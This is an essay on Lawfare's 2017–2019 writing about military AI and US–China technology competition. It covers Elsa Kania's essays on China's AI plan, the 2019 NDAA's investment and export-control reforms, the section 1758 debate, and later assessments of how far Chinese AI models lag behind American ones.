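# Lawfare on military AI and US–China technology competition, 2017 to 2019

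## Lawfare and the technology policy it followed, 2017 to 2019

Lawfare is an American online publication on national security law and policy. Three friends started it as a blog on 1 September 2010: Robert Chesney of the University of Texas School of Law, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School, and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. For its first several years it mainly covered counterterrorism law. Between 2017 and 2019 it also published a smaller body of writing on artificial intelligence, covering China's plans for the technology, the Pentagon's existing uses of it, and whether American law could or should slow its spread. Congress and the Pentagon were making lasting decisions on these questions in the same years, so most of the posts were written before the results of those decisions were known.

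The word "lawfare" usually means the use of law as a weapon of war. The site's founders extended it to what they saw as America's "war with itself over the law governing its warfare with others", a phrase repeated in Texas Law's profile of the site, *Chesney’s Lawfare Blog Makes Headlines, Reaches 10 Million People a Year* (2017). The non-profit Lawfare Institute published the site, and posts from these years carry the line "in cooperation with Brookings". Wittes edited the site while holding a Brookings fellowship, summer interns applied through Brookings, and in an early appeal for donations Wittes called the institution a "dreamy partner" for a small non-profit. Lawfare took no collective editorial positions, according to Texas Law, and by 2017 it had more than 60 names on its masthead. An essay on China or export controls was therefore its author's opinion, and other contributors did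 disagree.

The early readers were mostly people who worked on the subject. In *Welcome to the New Lawfare*, Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2015) counted 490,000 users in a little over five months, and listed the White House, the CIA, the Senate and the departments of Defense, State and Justice among the networks that sent the most traffic. They wrote that many government lawyers got their own agencies' briefs from Lawfare rather than from internal servers. The audience changed after the 2016 election and the start of the first Trump administration. Texas Law reported that the site was on pace for nearly 10 million unique visitors in 2017, helped by a tweet in which the president cited a Lawfare post, mistakenly believing that it supported his travel restrictions.

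In *September 11 and the History of Lawfare*, Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2021) wrote that the publication began in conversation with a small group of government lawyers and became a mass-market product in the Trump years. They attributed the shift in its subject matter to whatever its writers cared about, and mentioned the return of great-power competition as one cause. They did not mention artificial intelligence. That omission seems to reflect its place on the site fairly, because most of the new readers had come for the Mueller investigation and the AI posts were a sideline. The government readership is a better reason than the mass audience to think those posts mattered, though traffic from a Pentagon network proves only that somebody there opened the page.

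Lawfare's posts from a few weeks in early 2017 include signed essays, book reviews, conference notices and two regular round-ups, "The Week That Was" and "The Week That Will Be". Its podcasts also covered AI. In December 2017, Baker (2017) interviewed the China analyst Elsa Kania on *The Cyberlaw Podcast* about whether AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best Go players, had set off an arms race with China.

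### Events and terms

Six events give the period its shape.

- **April 2017.** The Pentagon starts Project Maven, a program to apply machine learning to military data, beginning with drone video.
- **July 2017.** China's State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the AI development plan), with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.
- **August 2018.** President Trump signs the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019.
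- **November 2018.** The Commerce Department publishes a notice asking for comment on which emerging technologies need export controls.
- **February 2019.** The Pentagon makes public its first AI strategy.
- **November 2019.** The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the NDAA had created, delivers its interim report.

*Dual-use technology*, a legal term that recurs throughout Lawfare's coverage of these events, is technology with both civilian and military applications. Machine learning is an awkward case because the methods that sort holiday photographs can also pick out vehicles in drone footage. Kania (2017), in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan*, gave the example of Neurala, a small Boston start-up whose AI software grew out of work for the US Air Force and NASA. In 2016 it took money from a Chinese investor, Haiyin Capital. This was ordinary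 commercial fundraising, but the technology had obvious military uses. Robert Williams (2018), also writing in Lawfare, argued that if technology is anything that extends human capability, then almost any technical lead over a competitor is also a potential military lead. If Williams is right, the label "dual-use" does little to help government officials decide which technologies are worth controlling.

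The United States had two main legal tools for doing that. One was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or *CFIUS*, a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. CFIUS can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, or send it to the president, who can block it. Many deals fail before then. Stanton and Zhao (2018) reported in *SinoTech* that in early 2018 a Chinese state-backed fund gave up its purchase of Xcerra, an American hardware-testing company, because of doubts that the deal would pass review. In 2017 Congress was worried about transactions that might never reach the committee, such as joint ventures, minority stakes and early investments in start-ups.

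The other tool, *export licensing*, covers American technology going abroad, while CFIUS covers foreign investment in the United States. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive dual-use goods, software and technical know-how. Whether a company needs a license to export a listed item depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. The two tools overlap in practice, since a foreign firm that fails to buy a company may still try to buy or license what the company makes.

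### The posts that carried the subject

Most of the argument came from Kania, who wrote three essays for Lawfare in 2017. The first, on 20 June, responded to a bill that Senator John Cornyn was drafting to tighten CFIUS review of Chinese investments. The second, on 28 July, appeared eight days after China released the AI development plan. The third, on 19 September, dealt with the risks of American, Russian and Chinese military AI. All three are short, written for a policy audience, and end with recommendations. Kania reads Chinese and quoted the plan and officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), giving key phrases in the original. Few American commentators on AI policy could have done so at the time.

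In mid-2017 Kania was not yet an established think-tank figure. That July, China Brief (2017), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, described her as an analyst of the PLA's thinking on emerging technologies who was helping to found a research start-up. Her earlier employers included the Defense Department and the security company FireEye. By November, when she published *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a long study of Chinese military AI, she was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Lawfare's pages now show a later, more senior title beneath all three essays. On 19 July 2018, less than a month before the president signed the NDAA, she testified before the House intelligence committee in *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership* (Kania, 2018).

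She also wrote for other outlets, and comparing them helps show what Lawfare was for. In the same month as the second essay, she wrote *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) for The Diplomat. It is a general account of the AI development plan and covers its economic targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The Lawfare essay omits those targets and concentrates on the parts of the plan that posed a problem for American law: China's intention to acquire technology and talent abroad, and *military-civil fusion*, the national policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies.

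SinoTech was a bi-weekly digest of legal and policy news about technology in China and the United States. David Stanton and Wenqing Zhao wrote the first installment, which appeared on 8 March 2018. Stanton was then a second-year student at Yale Law School and Zhao a first-year, and both were student fellows of the school's Paul Tsai China Center. Rachel Brown and Preston Lim wrote later installments. The format was three reported stories, followed by a list of brief items and a guide to commentary elsewhere. The first post's stories covered the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei's campaign to build 5G networks abroad, Apple's transfer of Chinese users' iCloud data to servers in China, and an American complaint at the World Trade Organization about Chinese restrictions on moving data across borders. AI appears only in that post's reading guide, which points to Kania's work on quantum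 computing and to a New America paper on the early signs from China's AI push.

In early 2018, telecommunications equipment and data came ahead of AI in the technology quarrel between the two countries, at least for the two students who were summarizing the news. Anyone who reads only the AI essays could easily miss this. The students' digest offers little argument, but it is useful as a dated record of what was known in a given fortnight, including the errors. Stanton and Zhao had to correct a statement that CFIUS had rejected the chipmaker Broadcom's bid for its rival Qualcomm, when the committee had postponed its vote and ordered a full investigation.

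### One statute

The third kind of post was the legal explainer, and the most important one here is Lawfare's *What's in the New NDAA*. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes military spending, though Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Presidents find it politically hard to veto a defense bill, so members of Congress add measures to it that might stall on their own, including some that the White House dislikes. Both chambers had passed the final text of the 2019 act by 1 August 2018, the first time since 1988 that Congress had sent the bill to the president before its August recess. Trump signed it on 13 August at Fort Drum, an army base in New York State.

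The speech at the signing was about military pay and $716 billion in funding. Technology policy was further down, scattered across the act:

| Part of the NDAA | What it did |
|---|---|
| Section 238 | Told the defense secretary to plan and pursue work on AI |
| Section 889 | Barred federal agencies from buying certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, including Huawei's and ZTE's |
| Section 1051 | Created the NSCAI |
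| From section 1701 | The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which widened the investments CFIUS can review |
| From section 1751 | The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gave export controls on dual-use technology a new legal basis |

A single law created the AI commission and reformed both investment review and export control. The ban on Huawei equipment also followed an earlier proposal. Stanton and Zhao had reported in March that Senators Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio were proposing a bill to keep Huawei and ZTE out of government purchasing, and a similar prohibition became law five months later.

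The explainer discusses the commission in a single paragraph under cyber operations and AI, and covers FIRRMA and ECRA separately under foreign investment and trade. Its discussion of export controls is fairly calm. The previous export statute had lapsed in 1994, and presidents had since kept the system running by executive order under emergency powers. ECRA mostly restored a statutory basis for the existing practice. The exception was section 1758, which instructed the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Lawfare called this the most substantial change in ECRA but gave it only one sentence. Section 1758 became the most contested part of the law for people working on AI because nobody had yet specified which technologies the phrase covered.

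The explainer's choice of provisions creates a bias that is easy to miss. It leaves out those on research and development and on buying new equipment, where one would expect to find much of what Congress did to build up American technology. Although it includes Section 238, it gives the overall impression of a law that mainly restricts, when the act itself was more mixed.

### Two disputes

A year before the NDAA passed, people were already debating whether to restrict China's access to American AI or build up American research. On 14 June 2017, Reuters' *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017) reported that Washington was preparing to scrutinize Chinese investment in American AI companies more closely, for fear that technology developed in the United States would strengthen China's military. The same month, in Defense One's *How Not to Win an AI Arms Race With China*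 (2017), a former senior White House official and several academics said that Cornyn's proposal, as they understood it, rested on a basic misunderstanding of the state of AI research. Kania (2017), in *Beyond CFIUS*, thought a narrow reform of CFIUS would help, but that research funding and the competition for talent would matter more. The value of restriction depends on how much of AI can be held back. If the important knowledge is already in published papers and in the heads of people who can change jobs, restriction achieves little and may drive investment away from American start-ups. A targeted restriction could work if AI depends on a few things that are hard to copy, such as specialized chips.

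The other dispute was over how fast the military should adopt AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, said in June 2017 that it was "hubris" to suppose that America's rivals were less capable of innovation, and his program's goal was to have algorithms in a war zone by the end of that year. Kania (2017), in *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution*, worried that such haste might be dangerous even with software that never fires a weapon. A program that misreads a satellite image can give commanders a false alarm in a crisis, so she wanted robust testing and independent ways of catching errors. She had quoted Shanahan's warning with approval in June, but she did not think that taking China seriously as a competitor meant fielding the technology as quickly as possible.

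## China's 2017 AI plan and the case for building American capacity

Kania made the case for research and talent in June and July 2017, just before and just after China released the AI development plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, had the whole document in English by 1 August, and Kania was one of the four translators. Most of it has little to do with weapons or with the United States. There are passages on smart farms, court records, care for the elderly and university degrees in AI. The State Council set goals for three dates, each with targets for the size of the industry:

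| Date | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. Industry size is a poor guide to scientific ability, since a country could reach the 2030 figure by selling enough face-recognition cameras. The drafters acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far less top AI talent than it needed.

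To close those gaps, the State Council wanted to draw on foreign as well as domestic "innovation resources". Officials were to help Chinese AI companies buy foreign firms, take stakes in them, fund start-ups and open research centers abroad, and to encourage foreign companies to open laboratories in China. The plan made it harder for American officials reviewing Chinese investments in 2017 to treat each deal as a purely private decision.

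The plan devotes one paragraph to military-civil fusion and mentions it a few times elsewhere. Officials were to set up regular channels between universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry, and to apply AI to command decisions, "military deduction" (roughly, war-gaming) and equipment. The State Council wanted technology to move in both directions, with defense laboratories passing theirs to civilian firms too, although Kania's posts focus on the civilian-to-military direction. The paragraph's verbs are mostly "promote", "encourage" and "guide", and it assigns no duty to any particular company and sets aside no money.

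### Kania's argument

Kania opened the 20 June post by rejecting the assumption, which she thought dangerous, that China only copies and cannot innovate. She accepted that China stole industrial secrets on a large scale, but concluded from its publications, patents and investment that it could compete with the United States in AI and might overtake it. She wrote that America might keep an edge for a while but was "unlikely to sustain a decisive advantage in the long term".

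Kania's reason was the way AI research spreads. Private companies do most of the leading work because they have the money and many of the best people. Earlier military breakthroughs had little immediate commercial use, but AI can make money at once, so companies have strong motives to move data, staff and capital across borders. Investment screening and export controls had worked better when the United States was the only source of important inventions, and Kania doubted that they would work as well for AI, which has several.

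She saw this as a security problem because of military-civil fusion. Early in 2017, China had set up a commission headed by Xi Jinping to direct the policy. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Chinese military's science and technology commission, wanted the armed forces to share in building and using AI. A civilian advance could therefore end up with the PLA, even if the engineers behind it had no military purpose.

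If civilian technology can reach the PLA, the government has a reason to screen Chinese investment, but if AI spreads regardless, screening will achieve little. Kania accepted both premises, so she wanted CFIUS reform to be narrow and focus on critical components such as AI chips. On 28 July she added that the United States had published a research plan for AI in 2016 but still had no national strategy to match China's.

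If results spread so fast that restriction is nearly futile, American research money also pays for Chinese progress, a problem neither post addresses. The best reply is probably that people and companies move more slowly than papers, so the country where a discovery happens gets a lead of some months, a group of trained researchers and perhaps the firm that sells the product. That reply makes recruiting and keeping talent the strongest of her proposals, but gives less support to her call for more research funding.

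### How good was the evidence?

Kania's examples of Chinese activity in the United States vary in quality. In June she wrote that Baidu, the search company, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had both established AI laboratories in Silicon Valley. Baidu had opened one in 2014 and planned another, but in her July post she reported only that Tencent had announced plans to open a center in Seattle.

Kania's two main figures are less reliable. Her claim that China would hold 30 percent of the world's data by 2030 was a consultancy's projection, made thirteen years ahead. She also wrote that China had an estimated 43 percent of the world's trained AI scientists, without naming the source. Gregory Allen, who met officials and executives on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, reported a much lower share in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Tsinghua University researchers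 had counted 204,575 AI specialists worldwide at the end of 2017, with 18,232 (9 percent) in China and 28,536 (14 percent) in the United States. Among top specialists, China had 977 and the United States 5,518. The two estimates may define an AI scientist differently, but the definitions would have to differ greatly to produce a nearly fivefold gap. The lower figure supports Kania's policy better, because it suggests that the United States had a lead in talent worth defending.

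The Boston start-up Neurala did receive Chinese investment, but Kania reported only concern that China might gain access to its technology. She did not show that any of it had reached the PLA. A more telling case in her July post is the joint center that CETC, a state-owned Chinese defense conglomerate, had set up with the University of Technology Sydney to work on big data, AI and quantum technology. CFIUS could not review a partnership in Australia, however Congress rewrote the rules. Huawei's $1 million research partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, was not an acquisition either. Both cases support her view that investment screening covered only part of the problem.

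### A ban that bans very little

On 13 April 2018, at a United Nations meeting on lethal autonomous weapons, China's delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous ones but stressed that it meant a ban only on their use. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons.

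A position paper that China had submitted a few days earlier gave her better evidence than the coincidence of dates. In it, Chinese diplomats described a lethal autonomous weapon by five features:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns by itself, in ways that go beyond what humans expect.

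Most people would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it patrolled a desert, identified tanks by image recognition and fired on them without human approval, even if its operator could recall it. Such a drone would have the first two of the five features in China's definition, because it is lethal and no human takes part in the attack unless the operator recalls it. But it would lack the third, because the operator can stop it, and the fourth, because it distinguishes tanks from trucks and so is not indiscriminate. It would also lack the fifth unless it rewrote its own behavior in the field. Kania read the definition as requiring all five features, and on that reading China could use the drone under its own proposed ban. Even a weapon with all five would be legal to develop and build, because the ban covered only use.

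The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The desert drone easily fits that definition. Allen, in the CNAS report, called the diplomats' definition "bizarrely narrow" and thought a ban on those terms would be useless. Probably no general would want a weapon that nobody can switch off. Kania made a similar point about the PLA, whose commanders are reluctant to give junior personnel much freedom, let alone machines. A Chinese chatbot had already gone offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

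China's intentions are less certain. Kania suspected that China was trying to put pressure on democracies, where public opinion has more influence on the armed forces, while leaving the PLA unconstrained. But the government could also have been undecided. In December 2016 it supported a binding agreement modeled on the ban on blinding lasers. The April 2018 paper dropped that support, and days later the delegation asked for a ban. China wanted the same freedom of action as the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain, which all openly rejected a ban, but its diplomats also got some credit for restraint.

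### Rival readings of the plan

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) contains three separate commentaries by translators of the AI development plan, who disagreed about how to interpret it. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre saw an ordinary product of Chinese central planning. He argued that, unlike the American Moon program with its one clear objective, the plan had dozens of objectives and little on how to reach them beyond spending money. In his view, some phrases were there only to keep rival ministries happy, and military modernization was one purpose among several, alongside managing health care costs for an aging population and traffic in the big cities. He still expected the government to spend heavily on the plan and warned against dismissing it as paperwork.

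Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, who wrote the second commentary, thought that a science ministry with declining influence was using AI to stay relevant. Private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. They wrote that China would probably be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, but that the government's plan might not be the reason. Their view counts against the idea that the plan drives Chinese AI, but it fits Kania's point that private firms do most of the leading work.

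Kania wrote in Lawfare that China "has the capacity to take full advantage of the dual-use character" of AI. Four days later, in the third commentary, Kania conceded that moving AI breakthroughs from one field to another would "not necessarily be straightforward". The later statement is more careful and would have helped readers of the Lawfare post.

Allen's conversations a year later support Kania's account of the leadership's ambitions. Xi had led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, and China's National University of Defense Technology had founded two military AI and robotics centers, which together had more than 200 researchers. But the people Allen met also worried about China's dependence on other countries. More than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors, and American companies had written most of the software that Chinese developers used to build their products.

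A published plan is decent evidence of what a government wants, especially when leaders keep returning to it, as Xi did with the 2017 plan. It is poor evidence of capacity, and the 2017 plan listed China's deficiencies at some length. It is even weaker evidence that civilian technology is reaching the military, since a government may tell universities and arms makers to cooperate because they aren't already doing so. A record of what the PLA bought, and from whom, would be better evidence.

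### What the PLA bought

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts that the Chinese authorities published in 2023 and 2024. CSET found that the old state defense companies still lead this market, but that nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it analyzed reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these private vendors were founded after 2010. As a group, they won 764 contracts, more than any other category of supplier. They averaged only about three contracts each, so the typical private vendor seems to be a small participant. Some universities without well-documented defense ties also won military work.

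The procurement notices, which show many civilian companies selling AI to the PLA, support Kania's claim much better than anything available in 2017. However, they don't reveal whether the products work, and the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most secret purchases. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the state also offers subsidies and tax breaks to persuade civilian firms to adapt their products, which would be unnecessary if fusion were automatic.

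Kania also wrote in June 2017 that the PLA seemed especially interested in AI for command decisions. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The requests included decision-support systems and tools for sensors and for merging data, and they covered every domain of warfare. McFaul argued in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that this breadth showed how little the United States could do to constrain Chinese military modernization. Kania had made a similar argument eight years earlier.

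### How close is Chinese AI?

Kania's forecast of near-parity specified no date or measure, so it is hard to prove wrong. Whether it had come true by 2026 depends heavily on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". It relies on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, which the report describes as a 2.7 percent lead. The percentage means little, because these scores have no natural zero. Under the usual formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That is close, but Arena measures which answers people like, and companies can tune their models to it.

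The gap between Chinese and American models is wider on harder tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen. The model scored 90 percent on well-known public science questions, against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44 percent on an unpublished programming test, against 78. Combining its results, CAISI (2026) judged the model about equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of only two months.

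Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), it ranked third in the world on one index that month and ninth by mid-September. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, tried it on hacking tasks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries, so a model some months behind the best can still be capable of doing damage.

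Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), estimated China's lag at six to eight months and thought it was steady. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought it might reach nine. So Kania was right that the United States would not pull far ahead, and China has not overtaken it at the frontier. But Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. This arguably meets the State Council's 2025 goal of leading in some technologies.

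Her account of why China would keep up has proved less accurate. She expected China to become more independent, whereas McGuire argued that it was becoming more reliant on American technology. The White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, using data it had illicitly obtained from American labs through *distillation*. A developer distills a rival's model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Knowledge spread quickly, as Kania predicted, but American chips, which the United States has since restricted, were much harder to replace.

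### Protecting what America has

Kania treated theft as a secondary matter, but it was the main concern of *Artificial Intelligence* by James Baker (2018). Baker is a former general counsel of the FBI, and not the Baker who hosts *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. In a series that began on 15 August 2018, two days after Trump signed the NDAA, he argued that spies would want processors, software, sensors and data, as well as the few people who know how to put them together. He wanted counterintelligence officers to draw up a "heat map" of these assets because they could not defend everything.

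Baker (2018), in *Counterintelligence Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, worried most about data. He wrote that even unsophisticated algorithms can do well with enough of it, and that this might explain why China stole so much. His example was the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers took the files of people with security clearances, including his own, though he did not say who was responsible. According to Allen's CNAS report, training data is mostly specific to one use, so health records will not help anyone build a driverless car. This partly answers Baker's concern and makes Kania's figure about China's share of the world's data less significant. It does not address the next danger Baker described, that a rival could use AI to predict and manipulate Americans or to spot FBI surveillance, because files on American officials are the right data for studying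 those officials.

Baker expected front companies, planted insiders and break-ins. Someone copying a model through distillation needs none of these, since they can pose as an ordinary customer. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that as of April 2026 it was unclear whether any American law forbade distillation. Baker, a counterintelligence lawyer, also asked for immigration policies that would attract and keep foreign experts, much as Kania had in arguing for American capacity. Lohn asked for such policies eight years later, and testified that American policies that drove foreign talent away had helped China recruit it.

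## Export controls on emerging technology and the objections to them

In section 1758 of ECRA, Congress had just given officials a task much like drawing Baker's heat map. The section sets out a procedure for choosing which technologies to control but does not list them.

### How section 1758 works

The U.S. Code now requires the president to run a permanent process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies". A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and is not already on the main control lists. Officials draw on public information, intelligence and what CFIUS has learned from reviewing foreign investments. They must weigh how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would stop it from spreading. They must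 also take public comment.

Once the government has identified an emerging technology, the commerce secretary must control its export. The secretary decides how strict the controls are, but must at least require a license for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, which have included China since 1989. Exporters can still apply for a license, and Commerce can grant it after several departments review the application. The secretary may also waive the requirement for some ordinary business, such as the sale of a finished product that a company generally offers to its customers.

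If only the United States controls a technology, buyers may turn to foreign competitors. The State Department therefore has to propose controls on each technology to the international groups that coordinate export controls. If a group has not adopted the proposal after three years, officials can decide whether to keep the U.S. control without it.

Congress thus wrote the main objections to export controls into the test. An official who found that Chinese laboratories already had a method would have a good reason not to control it. But officials only have to "take into account" these factors, and the law does not specify how to weigh them, so two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

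FIRRMA deals with foreign investment in technology that stays in the United States. CFIUS could previously review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. Zable (2018) explained in *The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* that the act also let CFIUS review smaller stakes in companies that deal with "critical technology", if the stake brought more than a financial return, such as a board seat or access to non-public technical information.

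FIRRMA's definition of critical technologies includes those identified under section 1758. One decision by Commerce could therefore require a license to export an AI technique and also expose a minority investment, like the Chinese stake in Neurala, to review. If Commerce identified no technologies, that part of the definition would cover nothing.

In June 2018, Stanton and Zhao reported that President Trump might use emergency powers to stop any company with at least 25 percent Chinese ownership from buying American firms with "industrially significant technology". He chose instead to rely on FIRRMA, a less blunt measure.

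### Fourteen categories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first publicly attempted to list emerging technologies on 19 November 2018. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) named fourteen categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight, and gave the public 30 days to comment. It imposed no controls, and BIS was still asking how to define an emerging technology.

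AI and machine learning made up one category, with eleven examples:

- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing
- planning
- audio and video manipulation, such as deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

Most of these categories are whole fields of research. "Planning" included scheduling and game playing, so read literally it covered chess programs. BIS described the categories as representative and said it would look within them for specific technologies. It also said it did not want to extend its authority to "fundamental research" (roughly, research intended for publication). The first nine entries are mostly software and methods. The United States later put most of its effort into the last two, cloud services and chips.

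Brown and Lim covered the notice in SinoTech on 28 November. They reported a warning from outside commentators that American firms faced "collateral damage" and might "scale back" AI development to avoid the controls. They also pointed out that AI development would be very hard to regulate because firms often do it by posting open-source software on the internet. Their phrase "proposed export controls" was slightly premature, though they told readers that the list was preliminary. Meanwhile, Nvidia, the American chipmaker, had just announced that it would sell its Xavier AI chip to three Chinese start-ups working on self-driving cars.

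### Controlling one company

On 29 October 2018, three weeks before the notice, Commerce used a much simpler way to restrict technology. It banned American companies from selling components to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Commerce did not have to decide whether memory chips were "emerging", because it used the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that nobody may supply with American goods without a license.

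Commerce gave a partly commercial reason, arguing that new Chinese production, probably using American technology, threatened the long-term survival of American firms that supplied memory chips for military systems. Brown and Lim discuss this alongside a lawsuit by Micron, an Idaho chipmaker. Micron claimed that Jinhua and a Taiwanese partner had lured away its engineers, who took about 900 files with them. Jinhua and its partner sued Micron in China, where a court ordered two Micron subsidiaries to stop selling certain memory products.

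Within a month of the ban, staff from Jinhua's American suppliers had left its factories and its expansion had stalled, although it was already looking for parts in other countries. ZTE had fared worse after Commerce cut it off from American parts in April 2018 for breaking a settlement over sanctions violations. According to Stanton and Zhao, more than 80 percent of ZTE's products used American components, and the company shut down operations in early May. The administration then agreed to lift the order in return for a $1 billion fine, new leadership and ten years of American monitoring.

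A ban on one company hurts it most when it depends on parts it cannot get elsewhere. But a president can give up the ban in negotiations, as Trump did with ZTE, and the ban does not cover companies that later enter the same business.

### Why control a technology at all?

Supporters of section 1758 could reply that officials should act before a technology's military use is obvious, because once it is, companies will already have sold the technology abroad. ECRA's statement of policy calls for regulating the release of critical technologies to foreigners "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". A joint venture in Shanghai can transfer the same know-how as the purchase of a start-up in Boston, but only the purchase would come before CFIUS.

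Military-civil fusion adds to the worry because a civilian buyer may pass the technology on to the military. Christopher Ashley Ford, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, made this point in a speech five days before the Jinhua ban. He accepted that engagement with China's technology sector might continue, but only "with due care". Supporters can also accept an imperfect control, since a delay of a year or two can be worthwhile if the technology affects a military balance.

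Opponents reply that a control on AI methods would certainly do harm and that its benefits are doubtful. An American company that needs a license for each sale may lose customers to a foreign rival with a similar product, and so lose the income that funds its research. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A broad control on deep learning could therefore have forced a California company to seek licenses for its own Chinese engineers, the people Kania wanted the country to attract. This is probably the most serious objection, because the control would damage American research even if it slowed China down.

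The disagreement comes down to how much of AI only the United States and a few allies can make.

### One program, sent two ways

If an American company posts the source code for a program that recognizes objects in photographs on a public website, a university laboratory in Shanghai can download it without a license, because software published this way is generally outside the export regulations. No official would have an opportunity to ask what the laboratory does. Adding computer vision to a control list would not have changed this, because BIS had said its jurisdiction would stay the same.

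In 2018, a company that kept its code secret and sold an ordinary image-recognition program mainly had to check that the buyer and the intended use were not restricted, because such software had no entry of its own on the control list. If officials had identified the program under section 1758, a sale to China would normally have needed a license. Commerce would have considered who would use the program and for what, and intelligence officials could have reported any threat. Commerce could still have exempted a standard product that the company sold to all its customers, so the control would have mattered most for custom work and source code.

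The license requirement would also have achieved little unless the secret program was much better than the free ones. The company could even have avoided the requirement by publishing its code, so a law meant to protect security would have given it a reason to release the program to everyone.

Unlike software, chips cannot be downloaded. Kania doubted the case for restriction in June 2017 but still named two kinds of chip that deserved closer scrutiny in Chinese deals. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were designed to draw images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Tensor processing units (TPUs) are Google's own chips for machine learning. Kania gave the point one sentence, in a discussion of investment rather than exports, so it was hardly a forecast, but it does describe where American policy ended up.

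### What the government controlled

Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explained that ECRA is the permanent legal basis for the export regulations. All the controls in this table therefore rest on ECRA in a broad sense, but only one came through section 1758.

| Date | What BIS controlled | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Software for training neural networks on geospatial images | A temporary procedure dating from 2012 |
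| August 2022 | Software for designing advanced chips, and three other technologies | Section 1758 |
| October 2022 | Advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Mainly regional-stability and end-use controls |
| January 2025 | Weights of some advanced AI models | Regional-stability control |
| November 2026 | Chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies | End-use control, with regional-stability licenses for five more countries |

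The regulations list "regional stability" as one of the standing reasons for control. An end-use control restricts an item based on what the buyer will do with it.

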